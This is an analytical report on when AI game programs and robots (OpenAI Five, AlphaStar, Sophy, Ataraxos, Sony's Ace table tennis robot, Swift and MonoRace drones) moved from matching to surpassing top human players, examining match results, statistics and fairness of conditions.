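OpenAI Five's single win over Team Secret makes 9 August 2018 a reasonable date for human-competitive play. Two weeks later, it lost both its games at the game's world championship. It then won all 12 of its listed games over the next eight months. The teams differed in strength, and the conditions, including who chose the heroes, changed from match to match, so the table does not cleanly measure one system against one standard.

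OpenAI Five beat the world champions in both games on 13 April 2019, but this is weak evidence that it was superhuman, because a team of equal strength would win two games out of two a quarter of the time. The following week OpenAI opened the system to the public, and it won 99.4% of 7,257 games. OpenAI counted the 3,140 games that opponents abandoned as wins, but leaving them out lowers the rate only to 99.0%. Such a large sample shows that ordinary players could not easily find a trick that beat the system, although 29 teams won a total of 42 games, so at least one team won more than once. These games are much weaker evidence of how the system would perform against the best teams.

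The retraining run is better evidence. Over ten months OpenAI repeatedly changed the network, the rewards and the simulator's rules, using techniques it called surgery to carry the trained network across each change. It then trained a new network, Rerun, from scratch on the final setup. Rerun used about a fifth as much computation as OpenAI Five and beat its final version in over 98% of games, a lead of at least 676 Elo points. If OG had been that far ahead of OpenAI Five in April, it would have had about a one in 2,500 chance of losing 2–0. As with AlphaGo Zero, this comparison with humans is indirect, combining a human match with a match between programs, and Rerun played no listed human opponents, but its lead is large enough to allow for considerable error.

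The closing interval for Dota 2 is eight months if the win over OG is enough proof, and about ten if Rerun is needed. Berner and colleagues date Rerun from 18 May to 12 June 2019, which is 25 days, but also say it lasted two months, so the end date is uncertain by several weeks.

These results all come from a reduced version of Dota 2. OpenAI Five could play 17 of the 117 heroes, and OpenAI removed a few items that let a player control several units. Hand-written rules controlled equipment purchases and the courier, the unit that delivers equipment. The system reacted in 217 milliseconds on average, slightly faster than the roughly 250 milliseconds Berner and colleagues give for people, and it read all the available information at once, while a human has to click through menus. Berner and colleagues don't think these differences distorted the comparison much, which seems fair for reaction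 time. The restriction to 17 heroes matters more, since professionals prepare for a game with a far wider choice.

### StarCraft II and the fairness dispute

DeepMind's AlphaStar played StarCraft II, in which each player gathers resources, builds an army and manages dozens of units in real time. According to *Time for AI to cross the human range in StarCraft* (Korzekwa, 2020), it beat the professional Grzegorz "MaNa" Komincz 5–0 on 19 December 2018, shortly after a successful match against his team-mate Dario "TLO" Wünsch. If AlphaStar and MaNa were equally good, AlphaStar would win 5–0 one time in 32. However, MaNa had finished around 13th in that year's championship circuit. Korzekwa concludes in the text only that AlphaStar was at a broadly high professional level, but his summary table gives 2018 as the end of the range from "beginner to superhuman".

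Players objected to the conditions on two grounds. AlphaStar averaged fewer actions per minute than a professional, but in battles it could issue bursts of precise commands that no human could match. In StarCraft, a small army with perfect control can beat a larger one, so average speed is a poor measure of this advantage. AlphaStar also read the whole visible map at once, while a person sees one screenful and has to use actions to move the camera. DeepMind trained another version that also had to move a camera, and MaNa beat it in a live game in January 2019. The loss ended AlphaStar's unbeaten record, but one game can't show how much the wider view had helped. Korzekwa notes that the more strictly its command speed is limited, the worse AlphaStar compares with people.

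DeepMind then gave AlphaStar a camera view, capped the number of actions in any five-second window and entered it on the public ranking ladder, where opponents did not know who they were facing. In October 2019 it reported in *Nature* that AlphaStar had reached the top league, Grandmaster, with all three of the game's factions and ranked above 99.8% of active players. This result is stronger than the 5–0 win because it came from many opponents under fairer rules. It is still short of superhuman, since the best players in the world are in the remaining 0.2%. AlphaStar's reported win over Serral adds little evidence that it was better than the best humans, because a best-of-five series has a winner even when the two sides are equal.

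The interval for StarCraft II is therefore still open. It began in December 2018, or in 2019 if the camera and action limits are required, and the ladder result does not close it. Taking the December matches at face value would put the start and end of the interval on the same day.

### Gran Turismo

Sony AI's racing program, Gran Turismo Sophy, drives simulated cars in a PlayStation game. The task requires continuous control at the limit of grip, which links it to the physical tasks. On 2 July 2021 three top drivers, each on a different track and with a "ghost" image of Sophy's car to follow, tried and failed to beat its lap times.

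On the same day, four copies of Sophy raced against a team of four leading Japanese drivers and lost 86–70. Each of the three races gave points from ten for first place down to one for eighth, and the last race counted double. Sony AI reported in *Nature* in 2022 that after the loss it enlarged the network, improved the training procedure and the mix of practice opponents, and adjusted some of the inputs and rewards. In the return match on 21 October, Sophy won 104–52. A team could score at most 116.

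Sophy was already ahead of human drivers in time trials at its first public test, but it took longer to beat them in traffic. In team racing, it went from a clear loss to a near-maximum score in 111 days, the shortest such interval among these projects. The exact margin means little, because there were only three races with four cars a side, and cars from the same team affect each other's positions. The overall improvement is harder to put down to luck, given how much the developers changed between the two events.

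Sophy's training time was of a similar order to AlphaGo Zero's. On one track, Sophy was faster than 95% of a reference group of human players within a day or two, then needed more than a week to cut the last tenths of a second from its lap time. It covered most of the gap between an average player and a champion in a small part of its training, and spent the rest on a gain that a casual player wouldn't notice.

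### Stratego and Generals.io

Stratego is slower than these video games but hides more information from its players. Each player secretly arranges 40 pieces and learns the identity of an opposing piece only when two pieces fight. There are over 10³³ possible arrangements, compared with 1,326 possible hands for a Texas hold'em player. AlphaGo's kind of search requires knowing the position, which is partly hidden in Stratego. A good player must also bluff, so the best policy chooses randomly among moves with the right probabilities.

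DeepMind's DeepNash (2022) mostly did not use search. *A Survey on Self-play Methods in Reinforcement Learning* (2024) reports that it ranked third among professional players on Gravon, an online games site, and won almost every match against earlier programs. That ranking is within the range of strong experts, so 2022 is a fair start for the closing interval. But Sokota, Vinitsky and colleagues (2025) say in *Scalable Decision Making for Games of Imperfect Information* that DeepNash did not reach the level of top humans. Both descriptions can be accurate, because a place on a website's ranking and a series against a world champion are different tests.

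Their own program, Ataraxos, brought search back. One network proposes moves and predicts results, as in AlphaGo Zero. A second network estimates the opponent's hidden pieces. Before each move, Ataraxos draws many possible arrangements from that estimate, plays its candidate moves forward in each, and shifts its move probabilities towards the moves that did well. It then picks a move at random according to those probabilities, which preserves the bluffing.

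In 2025 Ataraxos played 20 games against Pim Niemeijer, a four-time world champion whom Sokota and colleagues call the most decorated Stratego player of all time. It won 15, drew four and lost one. The match meets most of the conditions for a sound claim. Niemeijer played over three weeks, so he had time to prepare between games. The researchers told him that Ataraxos would not adapt to him, and they paid him extra for every win and draw. Counting draws as half a win, Ataraxos scored 85%, with a rough 95% range of 64% to 95%. If each side had been equally likely to win each of the 16 decisive games, the chance of Ataraxos winning at least 15 would have been about 1 in 3,900. Visitors to the world championship that August also lost 38 of 40 games to it, which makes it less likely that Niemeijer's style happened to suit the program.

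Stratego took about three years from DeepNash to Ataraxos, much longer than Go or Dota 2. Most of that time passed before anyone had a good enough method, and a university budget was then sufficient. Ataraxos's main networks were trained in one week on 16 high-end graphics processors, plus four days on four of them for the piece-guessing network, at a total cost of a few thousand dollars. Sokota and colleagues estimate that this training run used about 1/500 as much computation and 1/30 as many games as the earlier work.

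In *Superhuman AI for Generals.io Using Self-Play Reinforcement Learning*, Straka, Lisý and Schmid (2026) trained an agent for an online strategy game in which two players expand armies across a partly hidden grid, moving every half second. An earlier agent reached the top 25 on the public ranking using recordings of expert games, extra rewards and a collection of practice opponents. The new agent trains only against its current version and is rewarded only for winning.

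Such a sparse reward makes early training difficult because a program that moves at random almost never captures the enemy base, so it has almost no reward to learn from. Straka and colleagues started with the two bases two to six squares apart, close enough for random play to win sometimes, and increased the distance in five stages. Training took seven days on four graphics processors.

The agent then came first in ten consecutive weekly rankings over two months. It beat the two strongest human players 189–67 and 32–18. The first score clearly shows that the agent was stronger. The second, over 50 games, puts its win rate between about 50% and 76%, which only just excludes an even match. Generals.io has several thousand active players, while Dota 2 had at least half a million online at any one time, so the best human is probably easier to beat in Generals.io. Even so, three researchers could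 get a public number-one ranking in a real-time game in 2026 with four graphics processors, whereas OpenAI needed up to 1,536 in 2019 for the learning step alone.

### What the curves leave out

A training curve covers only the final run and leaves out earlier work on the project. OpenAI gives 30 June 2018 as the start of OpenAI Five's training, but its match list begins on 6 June with four wins over amateur and in-house teams, which came from work before that run. OpenAI had also shown a one-on-one version at the 2017 world championship. The run itself lasted ten months, but because of restarts and abandoned changes, the network trained for only 180 days.

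Rerun repeated the project with hindsight. Its training curve leaves out the original exploratory work, which used five times as much computation. Berner and colleagues point out that they could not have started with Rerun, because its code contained what they had learned from the first run.

Other projects also relied on work done before the final training run. DeepMind tuned AlphaGo Zero's search with a network from a preliminary run, then tuned it again before the 40-day run. Sokota and colleagues found that Ataraxos depends on a schedule that gradually reduces the randomness in its play. If the randomness falls too slowly, the program stays weak, and if it falls too quickly, the program improves at first and then stops learning. The one week of training doesn't include the search for the right schedule. The underlying method goes back to a 2023 paper by Sokota and others.

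The ratings on the vertical axis can also mislead. OpenAI rated all the old versions of its system in the final edition of the game, which included heroes and actions the early versions had never trained with. Berner and colleagues say this makes the early versions look weaker than they were, and it probably explains part of a sudden rise late in the curve. In Stratego, Sokota and colleagues warn that Elo differences are unreliable because strong players randomise so much. A steep section of a curve may therefore reflect a real burst of learning or a change in how skill was measured.

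The main weakness of the training curves is that they rarely include games against people. No listed match shows how AlphaGo compared with top professionals between its match against Lee Sedol in March 2016 and its online games in January 2017, so it could have become superhuman in any of those ten months. OpenAI Five lost to professionals on 23 August 2018 and did not face another listed team until 5 October, when it won 3–0. Measured intervals run from one arranged match to another, and the change from matching to beating the best humans may have taken a few weeks within them. The start date can also be too late, because a program may have been able to win months before anyone arranged a match.

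The time between matching and beating the best humans can't be measured if a program first plays them after it has already surpassed them. Sokota and colleagues also built a version of Ataraxos for Barrage, a form of Stratego with eight pieces a side, and it won all four of its 50-game series against three of the top four players. No program had outperformed top humans at Barrage before. An earlier version must at some point have been about as good as those players, but it played only against itself.

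## Matches staged by the developers: table tennis and the first drone races

Table tennis robots need human opponents throughout development, both to test them and to supply realistic shots for training. A robot is therefore less likely than a game program to overtake the best players before it meets them. The result is an unusually full record of matches, against opponents ranging from beginners in 2024 to an Olympic medallist in 2026, and it includes many defeats. The developers arranged these matches themselves, so the conditions need as much attention as the scores.

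### Google DeepMind's robot, 2024

*Achieving Human Level Competitive Robot Table Tennis* (D'Ambrosio, Abeyruwan and colleagues, 2024) describes a Google DeepMind robot that played full matches against people it had not played before. The robot is a six-jointed industrial arm mounted on two rails, which let it move four metres side to side and two metres towards and away from the table. Two cameras track the ball 125 times a second.

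Seventeen small neural networks drive the arm, each trained for one kind of shot, such as a fast forehand to the right or a backhand return of an underspin serve. When the opponent hits the ball in a rally, a controller estimates from past results how likely each network is to return it. The controller adds a score for how well each network has worked against this opponent, then picks one at random, with higher-scoring networks more likely to be picked. This takes less than 20 milliseconds. The networks stay fixed during a match, so the robot adapts only by changing which ones it uses.

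To collect training shots, the team recorded 40 minutes of people playing each other, plus some balls from a launcher, and extracted the position, speed and spin of the ball at the start of about 2,600 shots. It trained the networks in a simulator to return those shots, let people play against the robot, added the new shots to the collection and trained again. Seven rounds took three months and involved more than 50 opponents, and the collection grew to 14,200 rally shots. D'Ambrosio and colleagues write that performance was still improving after the seventh round.

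A professional coach played against 59 volunteers and graded them. Of these, 29 came back to play three games each against the robot, which won 13 of the 29 matches.

| Opponents | Matches the robot won | Points the robot won |
|---|---|---|
| Beginners | 100% | 72% |
| Intermediate players | 55% | 50% |
| Advanced players | 0% | 34% |

The share of matches falls from 100% to zero while the share of points only halves. This follows from the way table tennis is scored. Suppose the robot wins each point with probability *p*, independently of the others, and that a single point settles a game at 10–10. Its chance of winning a game to 11 is

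g = sum over k from 0 to 10 of C(10 + k, k) × p¹¹ × (1 − p)ᵏ

where *k* is the number of points the opponent wins and C(10 + k, k) counts the orders in which the points can fall. The chance of winning at least two games out of three is then g² × (3 − 2g).

| Share of points | Share of games | Share of matches |
|---|---|---|
| 40% | 17% | 8% |
| 45% | 32% | 24% |
| 50% | 50% | 50% |
| 55% | 68% | 76% |
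| 60% | 83% | 92% |

A robot that raises its share of points from 45% to 55% goes from losing three matches in four to winning three in four. Real points aren't fully independent, but the pattern is robust. Even if a robot's skill rises steadily, its match results against a given player will change quickly, so a short interval between matching and beating the best table tennis players is partly due to the scoring.

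The rules differed from those of normal table tennis. The robot couldn't serve, so the human always did. Neither side could win or lose a point on the serve, so some skilled players tried risky serves. But the referee replayed any point in which the ball rose more than about two metres above the table, where the cameras lost sight of it. The referee was the coach who had graded the players, and he was also one of the paper's authors. The opponents had to use an unfamiliar paddle with motion-capture lights on it. The result is good evidence that the robot played at an intermediate amateur level under these rules, but it may well have been weaker under the usual ones.

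The robot won the first game against every beginner and intermediate player, but by the end of the three games the better intermediates had worked out that it struggled with underspin. It returned only about half the balls with slight underspin and almost none with heavy underspin. Players who mentioned underspin in their comments after the second and third games were significantly more likely to have won. They were also more skilled overall, so the tactic doesn't explain all of their success.

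### How Ace works

Spin was also the main technical problem for Ace, a table tennis robot from Sony's AI research division. Project staff say in Sony AI's *Inside Project Ace* (2026) that work began in 2020 and moved from juggling the ball to friendly rallies and then to competitive play. Peter Dürr, who leads the project, says earlier teams used good cameras and off-the-shelf robots but did not optimise either deeply. Sony designed its own arm and used specialised sensors from another part of the company.

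Ace has 12 sensors. Nine are cameras that take 200 images a second, and software combines their views to locate the ball in three dimensions to within millimetres. The other three are event-based sensors, in which a pixel sends a signal only when its brightness changes. Moving mirrors keep the ball in each event-based sensor's telephoto view, and the software uses the signals to measure the ball's spin up to 700 times a second. Spin makes the ball curve in the air and changes the direction of its bounce, so a robot using only the ball's position and speed would put its racket in the wrong place.

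According to Sony AI's *Outplaying Elite Table Tennis Players*, Ace's policy runs in a control loop that repeats 1,000 times a second, so Ace can correct a swing after starting it. Its total delay from seeing to moving is 20.2 milliseconds, compared with about 230 for elite players. A ball moving at 20 metres a second travels 40 centimetres during Ace's delay and 4.6 metres during an elite player's.

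Sony trained the policy by reinforcement learning in a simulator, starting from shots recorded in human play. During training, a second network, the critic, estimated how well each situation would turn out, and the algorithm used those estimates to adjust the policy. Sony gave the critic exact information about the simulated ball, while the policy received only the imperfect readings that real sensors would provide. The policy therefore had to learn to combine its sensor readings and anticipate the ball's path. Ace doesn't need the critic during a match, so it can play without exact information. Dürr says he did not expect this to work on a physical robot until he saw the results.

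The arm has eight joints, two that slide and six that rotate. Dürr says in Onmanorama's *Robot ‘Ace’ outplays humans, defeats top table tennis players* (2026) that competitive shots need at least eight joints: three to set the racket's position, two for its angle, and three for the speed and strength of the stroke. The arm also carries a small cup for the ball, so Ace can toss it and serve with the same arm.

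Sony AI (2026) reports in a statement that, in the first published matches, Ace returned over 75% of balls at spins of up to 450 radians per second, or about 72 turns a second. Google DeepMind's robot had returned about 60% of topspin balls at 80 radians per second, or about 13 turns a second. The opponents and the methods of estimating spin were different, but neither could account for a more than fivefold difference in spin.

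### A year of matches

Ace's first published matches took place in April 2025, under the rules of Japan's professional league and with licensed umpires. Nature Asia's *Robotics* (2026), a press summary of the paper in *Nature*, says that the opponents were five "elite" players and two professionals, Minami Ando and Kakeru Sone. The elite players each had over ten years' experience and trained for an average of 20 hours a week. Ace won three of its five matches against them and lost both against the professionals. By game, it won seven of 13 against the elite players and one of seven against the professionals, according to SlashGear's *Sony's AI Robot Took On Human Table Tennis Pros*. Ace was therefore about level with very good amateurs and clearly below professionals.

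In December 2025 Ace beat a professional for the first time: Mayuka Taira, a finalist in the women's singles at the 2019 US Open. According to Sony's statement, Ace played four new opponents, beating both elite players and one of the two professionals. Sony also lists Akito Saeki and Rui Takenaka, who had both faced Ace before, as players in the December tournament, but its statement doesn't include their results. Those results would have been useful because both players already knew the robot. Takenaka has both won and lost matches against Ace, according to Onmanorama.

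Sony then set out to beat a ranked professional by the time the *Nature* paper appeared in April 2026. Sony AI's *What Happened After the Nature Paper* (2026) lists nine sessions against eight professionals. Each session had two to four best-of-three matches. Ace's score comes first throughout the table.

| Date in 2026 | Opponent | Best world ranking | Matches | Games | External umpires |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
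| 17 February | Nagao | 195, women | 3–0 | 6–0 | No |
| 26 February | Shiomi | 32, women | 3–1 | 7–3 | No |
| 4 March | Ono | 296, men | 0–3 | 0–6 | No |
| 18 March | Shiomi | 32, women | 2–0 | 4–0 | No |
| 18 March | Okano | 179, men | 2–0 | 4–0 | No |
| 25 March | Kihara | 13, women | 3–0 | 6–1 | Yes |
| 25 March | Ryuzaki | 99, men | 1–2 | 3–4 | Yes |
| 25 March | Igarashi | 211, men | 1–1 | 3–2 | Yes |
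| 21 April | Hirano | 5, women | 2–0 | 4–0 | Yes |

Ace won 17 of the 24 matches and beat seven of the eight players at least once. Its strongest results were against Miyuu Kihara, ranked 26th in the world that April, and Miu Hirano, who was ranked 31st and has won two Olympic silver medals in the women's team event. Ace took 68% of the points against Kihara and 70% against Hirano. By the calculation above, a player who takes just 60% of the points would normally win nine matches in ten.

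### What Sony changed

Between the two sets of matches, Sony altered almost every part of the robot.

| Part | April 2025 | 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Policy | A bank of networks, sampled for variety | One network with nine kinds of shot and about 4.5 million weights, roughly twice as many |
| Critic | About an eighth of the later size | About 51.5 million weights |
| Training shots | Recorded human play | Added shots from the *Nature* matches and from later play against professionals |
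| Serves | Found by a genetic algorithm | Found by a more efficient search, tested with varied tosses and mirrored for both sides |
| Simulator | Earlier models of flight, table bounce and racket contact | All three models updated with data from faster play |
| Arm | Lightweight links | Base more than 4 kg lighter, with stronger motors in two joints |
| Ball detection | About 10 milliseconds | 8.5 milliseconds |

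Sony also added a reward for getting into position early, because professionals' shots left the robot less time to react. The reward rises with how freely the arm can move when it hits the ball, and with the time between the bounce and the hit. It falls with the distance the robot's base moves in that time. The reward is therefore highest when the robot reaches the right place before the ball bounces and has time for a full stroke. Hirano noticed the effect when she played Ace, which seemed to be in position already whether she hit to the side or the middle.

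Sony made all these changes together, so the match results can't show how much any one of them contributed. The results also can't give a precise measure of the total improvement, because none of the 2026 opponents had played the April 2025 version. Sony AI reports that the newer Ace hits the ball faster and with more spin, which is consistent with the stronger motors, but a better policy could also produce harder shots. To test the changes separately, as DeepMind did with two of the changes to AlphaGo, Sony would have to refit the old motors and find professionals willing to play long series against each combination.

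Sony's team needed strong opponents to improve its simulator, a dependence that has no equivalent in Go. The team discovered only when people began hitting harder smashes that its model overestimated air resistance on very fast balls, which made them drop too soon in the simulator. A better model produced a better robot, which drew harder shots from its opponents, and those shots supplied the data for the next correction. Each round required new matches against people, which is one reason to measure Ace's progress in calendar months even though its policy learned in simulation.

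### How strong is Ace?

Sony claims that Ace can "consistently" outperform professional players, but the results support this much better for the women it played than for the men. Ace won 13 of 14 matches and 27 of 31 games against the four women, but only 4 of 10 matches and 10 of 22 games against the four men. Ono, whose best ranking was the lowest of the eight players, beat it in all three of their matches without losing a game. Okano lost all four of his games by wide margins. Ace won 48% of the points against the three men other than Okano, including Ono.

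The missing umpires seem to matter less. Sony's post says that licensed umpires officiated all the matches, but a footnote describes five of the nine sessions as internal assessments without external umpires. Ace's record was almost the same with and without them: it won ten of 14 matches in the internal sessions and seven of ten in the others. Its heaviest defeat, to Ono, also came in an internal session, and the fact that Sony published it makes it less likely that the post includes only favourable results. Still, Sony doesn't explain why sessions varied from two matches to four. Fixing the number in advance would have removed any suspicion that a session was stopped when the results were favourable.

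Four of the games ended 11–10, so the matches did not use the two-point winning margin of standard international rules. The change favours neither side. It makes close games depend slightly more on luck, but most of the games weren't close.

The opponents' lack of preparation is a more serious objection. All eight were new to Ace at their first match. Taira said after her December defeat that she couldn't read the robot's reactions or tell which shots it disliked. Hirano said she normally relies on an opponent's emotions to decide when to attack. Both difficulties might shrink with practice. Ryuzaki lost his first match 11–3, 11–2 and then won the next two, which suggests he learned quickly, but Igarashi won his first match and lost his second. Only Shiomi returned for a second session. She had won one of four matches in February and lost both of her matches three weeks later, though Sony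 may have improved the robot in between.

Hirano estimated that Ace could rank in the top ten among women and around 50th among men. She thought it made no mistakes in steady rallies, but that men with better serves or more power could break through its defence. Sony's measurements partly support her assessment, showing that the newer Ace matches professionals for shot speed but can't produce their highest spins. But her estimate for men looks too high, since Ace lost more matches than it won against men whose best rankings ranged from 99th to 296th. She had played only two matches against it, and the results include no current top-ten player of either sex.

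Ace is therefore human-competitive, but nothing published so far shows that it is superhuman. The start of the closing interval for table tennis depends on who counts as a top expert. The win over Taira in December 2025 is too weak by the standard that ruled out AlphaGo's win over Fan Hui, but the three wins over Kihara on 25 March 2026, with umpires present, are good enough, so the interval starts on that date. It had not ended when Sony published its results 11 weeks later. Peter Stone, Sony AI's chief scientist, had said in April that some people were still better than Ace.

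### Humanoid robots at the same table

A humanoid robot has a much harder job than Ace, whose arm stands on a powerful base made for this one task. The humanoid has to reach the ball, swing and recover while balancing on two legs. *Un robot humanoide que juega al tenis de mesa bastante decentemente* (Alvy, 2025) reports that in 2025 a humanoid called HITTER kept up a rally of 106 consecutive shots with a person, and compares its level to that of a decent beginner. A long rally is also easier than a match, because neither player is trying to make the other miss.

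Humanoid robots began playing table tennis competitively in 2026. On 15 June, the Chinese company AgiBot's Expedition A3 played a match that the Japanese edition of People's Daily Online called the first autonomous one by a full-size two-legged humanoid (人民網日本語版, *中国の人型ロボット、卓球の完全自律対戦を実現*, 2026). In August, 12 teams entered the first table tennis event at the World Humanoid Robot Games in Beijing. A team from Peking University and the Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence won the final 2–0 (Zhang, *Humanoid robots take on table tennis challenge at WHRG*, 2026). The robots in this tournament played one another, so the results are weak evidence of how they would do against people.

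At the opening of the same games, the A3 exchanged fast rallies with Ding Ning, an Olympic champion. Global Times' *Chinese robot rallies with Olympic champion Ding Ning* (2026) describes this as a showcase and gives no score. The robot tracked the game entirely through ten motion-capture cameras around the table. The rallies don't show that the humanoid had reached Ding's level, because a professional can keep a rally going with almost anyone.

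*From Hitter to Player* (Dong, Sun and colleagues, 2026) gives the clearest account of a humanoid's level of play. The robot, a Unitree G1 with 29 powered joints, played complete 11-point games against a recreational player, using an external system to track the ball. It first learned to return simulated balls to chosen spots on the table. It then practised rallies against a slightly earlier version of itself, so that it faced the kinds of balls that occur in real play. Finally, the researchers froze all its movement skills and trained a separate network to choose where to aim.

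Dong and colleagues froze the movement skills and could therefore measure the value of tactics alone, which Ace's upgrades don't allow. In simulation, they matched humanoid robots that differed only in how they chose targets. The robot with learned tactics won 89% of points against one that always aimed for the centre, 82% against one that aimed at random and 73% against one that always aimed away from its opponent. Effects this large suggest that Ace may also have room to improve, since it samples its shots for variety and Stone says that its tactics and strategy are its less developed parts. But the simulated robots were much weaker players than Ace's opponents, and professionals would leave fewer gaps to aim at.

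In 2026, one robot was beating players from the world's top 40 while other table tennis robots were playing hobbyists. The difference lies mostly in the robots' bodies and sensors. A date for "robots reaching professional level at table tennis" therefore applies to one purpose-built machine, and we can't infer from it when a general-purpose robot will reach that level.

### Swift against three drone pilots

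For the first drone races against champions, the developers also invited experts to their own venue. Kaufmann and colleagues held the races in June 2022 in a hangar near Zurich. Swift raced one pilot at a time over three laps, and both drones started together.

| Pilot | Main title | Races | Swift won | Pilot's best race |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alex Vanover | World champion, Drone Racing League | 9 | 5 | 17.96 seconds |
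| Thomas Bitmatta | Twice winner of an international cup | 7 | 4 | 18.75 seconds |
| Marvin Schaepper | Three-time Swiss champion | 9 | 6 | 21.16 seconds |

Swift's best race took 17.47 seconds. It won more races than it lost against each pilot, but it finished only one race ahead of Vanover and one ahead of Bitmatta. Reversing one result in either series would have given that pilot the lead.

Swift lost ten races. It collided with the other drone in four, hit a gate in four, and finished behind a faster pilot in two. Swift was usually faster when nothing went wrong, so its weakness was reliability. The pilots could also carry on after a crash if their drone still worked, which Kaufmann and colleagues had not trained Swift to do. A contest for the fastest single lap would have favoured Swift more than these races did, while a long tournament on damaged equipment would have favoured the pilots.

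Conditions were more equal than in most tests of this kind. An outside pilot designed the course, which had seven gates in a space 30 metres square and eight metres high, and the human pilots had a week to practise on it. The drones had the same weight and thrust, and Swift flew without external tracking. Swift had the advantage of an inertial sensor, since a pilot wearing video goggles can't feel the drone accelerate. The pilots had faster video, at 120 images a second, four times the rate of Swift's.

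Familiar surroundings also helped Swift. Its developers had corrected the simulator with data from real flights on this track, and its vision system relied on the track looking much as it did during training. A human champion can be competitive on a new course, in different light, after a few practice laps. Based on these races, June 2022 is a fair date for when autonomous drones became competitive with humans on a known indoor track. Later developers had to show both higher speed and fewer crashes in less familiar places.

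### CyberRunner

CyberRunner, a robot presented in 2023 by Thomas Bi and Raffaello D'Andrea of ETH Zurich, seems to have gone from novice to record holder in less than a day. It plays the wooden labyrinth game in which a player turns two knobs to tilt a board and steer a marble past holes. The robot has two motors to turn the knobs and an overhead camera to follow the marble. It practised on the real game without a hand-built simulator, learning to predict how the marble would move and using those predictions to get more out of each attempt. After about six hours of practice, it finished the maze roughly 6% faster than the best recorded human time. It also found ways to skip parts of the maze, which the researchers had to forbid. The comparison is fair in that it sets one best time against another, but few people compete seriously at this game and no human champion had the chance to respond.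 The robot improved from beginner to record pace in a single training run, so it took at most a few hours of practice to go from matching the human record to beating it. The task was about as favourable as a physical task can be, with a small board, two knobs and no opponent.

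## Public races and athletic records: drones, cars and running robots

Developers who stage a match choose the course, the date and usually the opponents, but in a public race an organiser makes those choices, and a machine that isn't ready on the day loses. Races also produce times and speeds, but courses and machines change along with the software, which makes results from different years harder to compare. Drones have a longer public record of this kind than racing cars or running robots.

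### Drone speeds from 2016 to 2025

The first autonomous drone races took place at IROS, an annual robotics conference. Bahnam and colleagues report the top speeds at those races and at later events.

| Year | Event | Top speed (metres a second) |
|---|---|---|
| 2016 | IROS, Daejeon | 0.6 |
| 2017 | IROS, Vancouver | 0.7 |
| 2018 | IROS, Madrid | 2.0 |
| 2019 | IROS, Macau | 2.5 |
| 2019 | AlphaPilot championship | 9.2 |
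| 2022 | Swift's races near Zurich | About 22 |
| 2025 | Abu Dhabi | 28.2 |

The top speed rose 47-fold in about eight and a half years, doubling every 18 months or so on average. The biggest jump between public contests came within 2019, when the AlphaPilot series gave every team the same hardware and offered a $1 million prize. The AlphaPilot teams also flew a different course from the one in Macau, so better software can't account for the whole jump.

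Top speeds also don't show how the drones compared with people, because a tight course slows everyone down. Direct races do compare them, but the margins in the 2017 and 2019 races below don't form a trend, because the course, the pilot and the drone were all different. Smithsonian magazine's *Human Beats AI in a Drone Race, But Just Barely* reports that the pilot Ken Loo narrowly beat an autonomous drone at NASA's Jet Propulsion Laboratory in 2017. Fortune (2019) reports that a drone from Delft University of Technology won the AlphaPilot championship in 12 seconds, then improved to 11 in a race against the professional Gabriel Kocher, who took six. The gap was much wider in 2019, though autonomous drones had not become worse.

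Crashes were already the main limit on speed in 2019. Only two drones completed the AlphaPilot final. A member of the runner-up team, from Zurich, told UZH News that its drone could complete the course reliably only at about five metres a second, and that it struggled in tight curves at seven or more.

### The Abu Dhabi knockout, April 2025

The Abu Dhabi Autonomous Racing League (A2RL) and the Drone Champions League, which runs races for human pilots, held the next big public contest in Abu Dhabi on 11 and 12 April 2025. Some press reports date the race to November, when A2RL held its car race that year.

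The conditions addressed several objections to Swift's races. The organisers built the drones and designed the track. The track was meant for both the AI teams and the human pilots, according to the Delft team's own announcement, MAVLab's *Autonomous Drone from TU Delft Defeats Human Champions in Historic Racing First*. Each autonomous drone had one forward-facing camera and an inertial sensor. The hall had no motion-capture system, and the organisers did not let the teams measure the track precisely. Each team got only 30 to 60 minutes of practice a day on the track over ten days, according to *Drift-Corrected Monocular VIO and Perception-Aware Planning for Autonomous Drone Racing* (Azhari, Han and colleagues, 2025), which describes the third-placed AI team's experience.

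A race was two laps through 11 gates, each with an opening 1.5 metres square. The best autonomous drones met the best human pilots in a knockout tournament, with a single race deciding each heat. Bahnam and colleagues, who built the Delft system MonoRace, list the organisers' times:

| Round | Winner | Time (seconds) | Loser | Time (seconds) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Quarter-final | MonoRace | 17.18 | Vicent | None |
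| Quarter-final | Killian | 24.07 | KAIST's drone | None |
| Quarter-final | Yuki | 23.06 | Fly for Future's drone | None |
| Semi-final | MonoRace | 16.59 | Killian | None |
| Semi-final | Yuki | 20.74 | Platonair | None |
| Race between the losing semi-finalists | Platonair | 19.14 | Killian | 19.71 |
| Final | MonoRace | None | Yuki | None |

(Platonair, another human pilot, reached the semi-finals through the remaining quarter-final. Bahnam and colleagues also quote 16.56 seconds for the fastest run, which is the drone's own timing of the same flight.)

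Neither finalist has a finishing time. A missing time in this list seems to mean that the drone did not finish. KAIST's drone, for example, has no time for its quarter-final, and Azhari and colleagues, who built it, report that it passed only eight of the 22 gates. The organisers still named Delft the winner, according to UAS Vision's *Artificial Intelligence Triumphs in World’s Most Sophisticated Autonomous Drone Race*, which reprints their release. Robin Ferede of the Delft team told the European Space Agency (ESA, 2025) that in the final tournament "our drone crossed the finish line first". That is hard to reconcile with the missing time, unless the timing failed or he was thinking of an earlier heat. The team's paper and announcement do not explain the organisers' decision. Perhaps MonoRace got further round the course before crashing, but this is a guess.

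None of the three opponents has a recorded time from their heat against MonoRace, so the evidence that MonoRace was faster comes from comparing different heats. Some of the human times are misleadingly slow. Killian finished in 24.07 seconds against a drone that had stopped before the end of its first lap, so he had little reason to hurry. The fairest human times to compare are probably the 19.14 and 19.71 seconds from the race in which two pilots pushed each other to the finish. MonoRace's best time was 13% shorter than the faster of those, and its slower finishing time was also shorter than both.

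MonoRace was therefore probably faster over two laps than three former world champions on similar equipment. Its wins are weaker evidence, because a drone exactly as good as its opponents would win all three heats one time in eight. Only one laboratory had reached this level. The KAIST drone's best time in the solo time trial was 36.8 seconds, more than twice MonoRace's time and slower than every human time listed.

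The journal article on MonoRace appeared on 14 October 2026, according to Live Science's *World's fastest AI-powered racing drone outflies the best human pilots*. By then a human champion had beaten the leading AI team in the same league, so anyone following only the journals would get the two results in the wrong order. Bahnam and colleagues write that MonoRace's software compares the gates it detects with their known positions, which contradicts Live Science's statement that the drone flew without a preloaded map. Using known gate positions seems fair, since human pilots also learn the course before they race.

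### Speed and crashes

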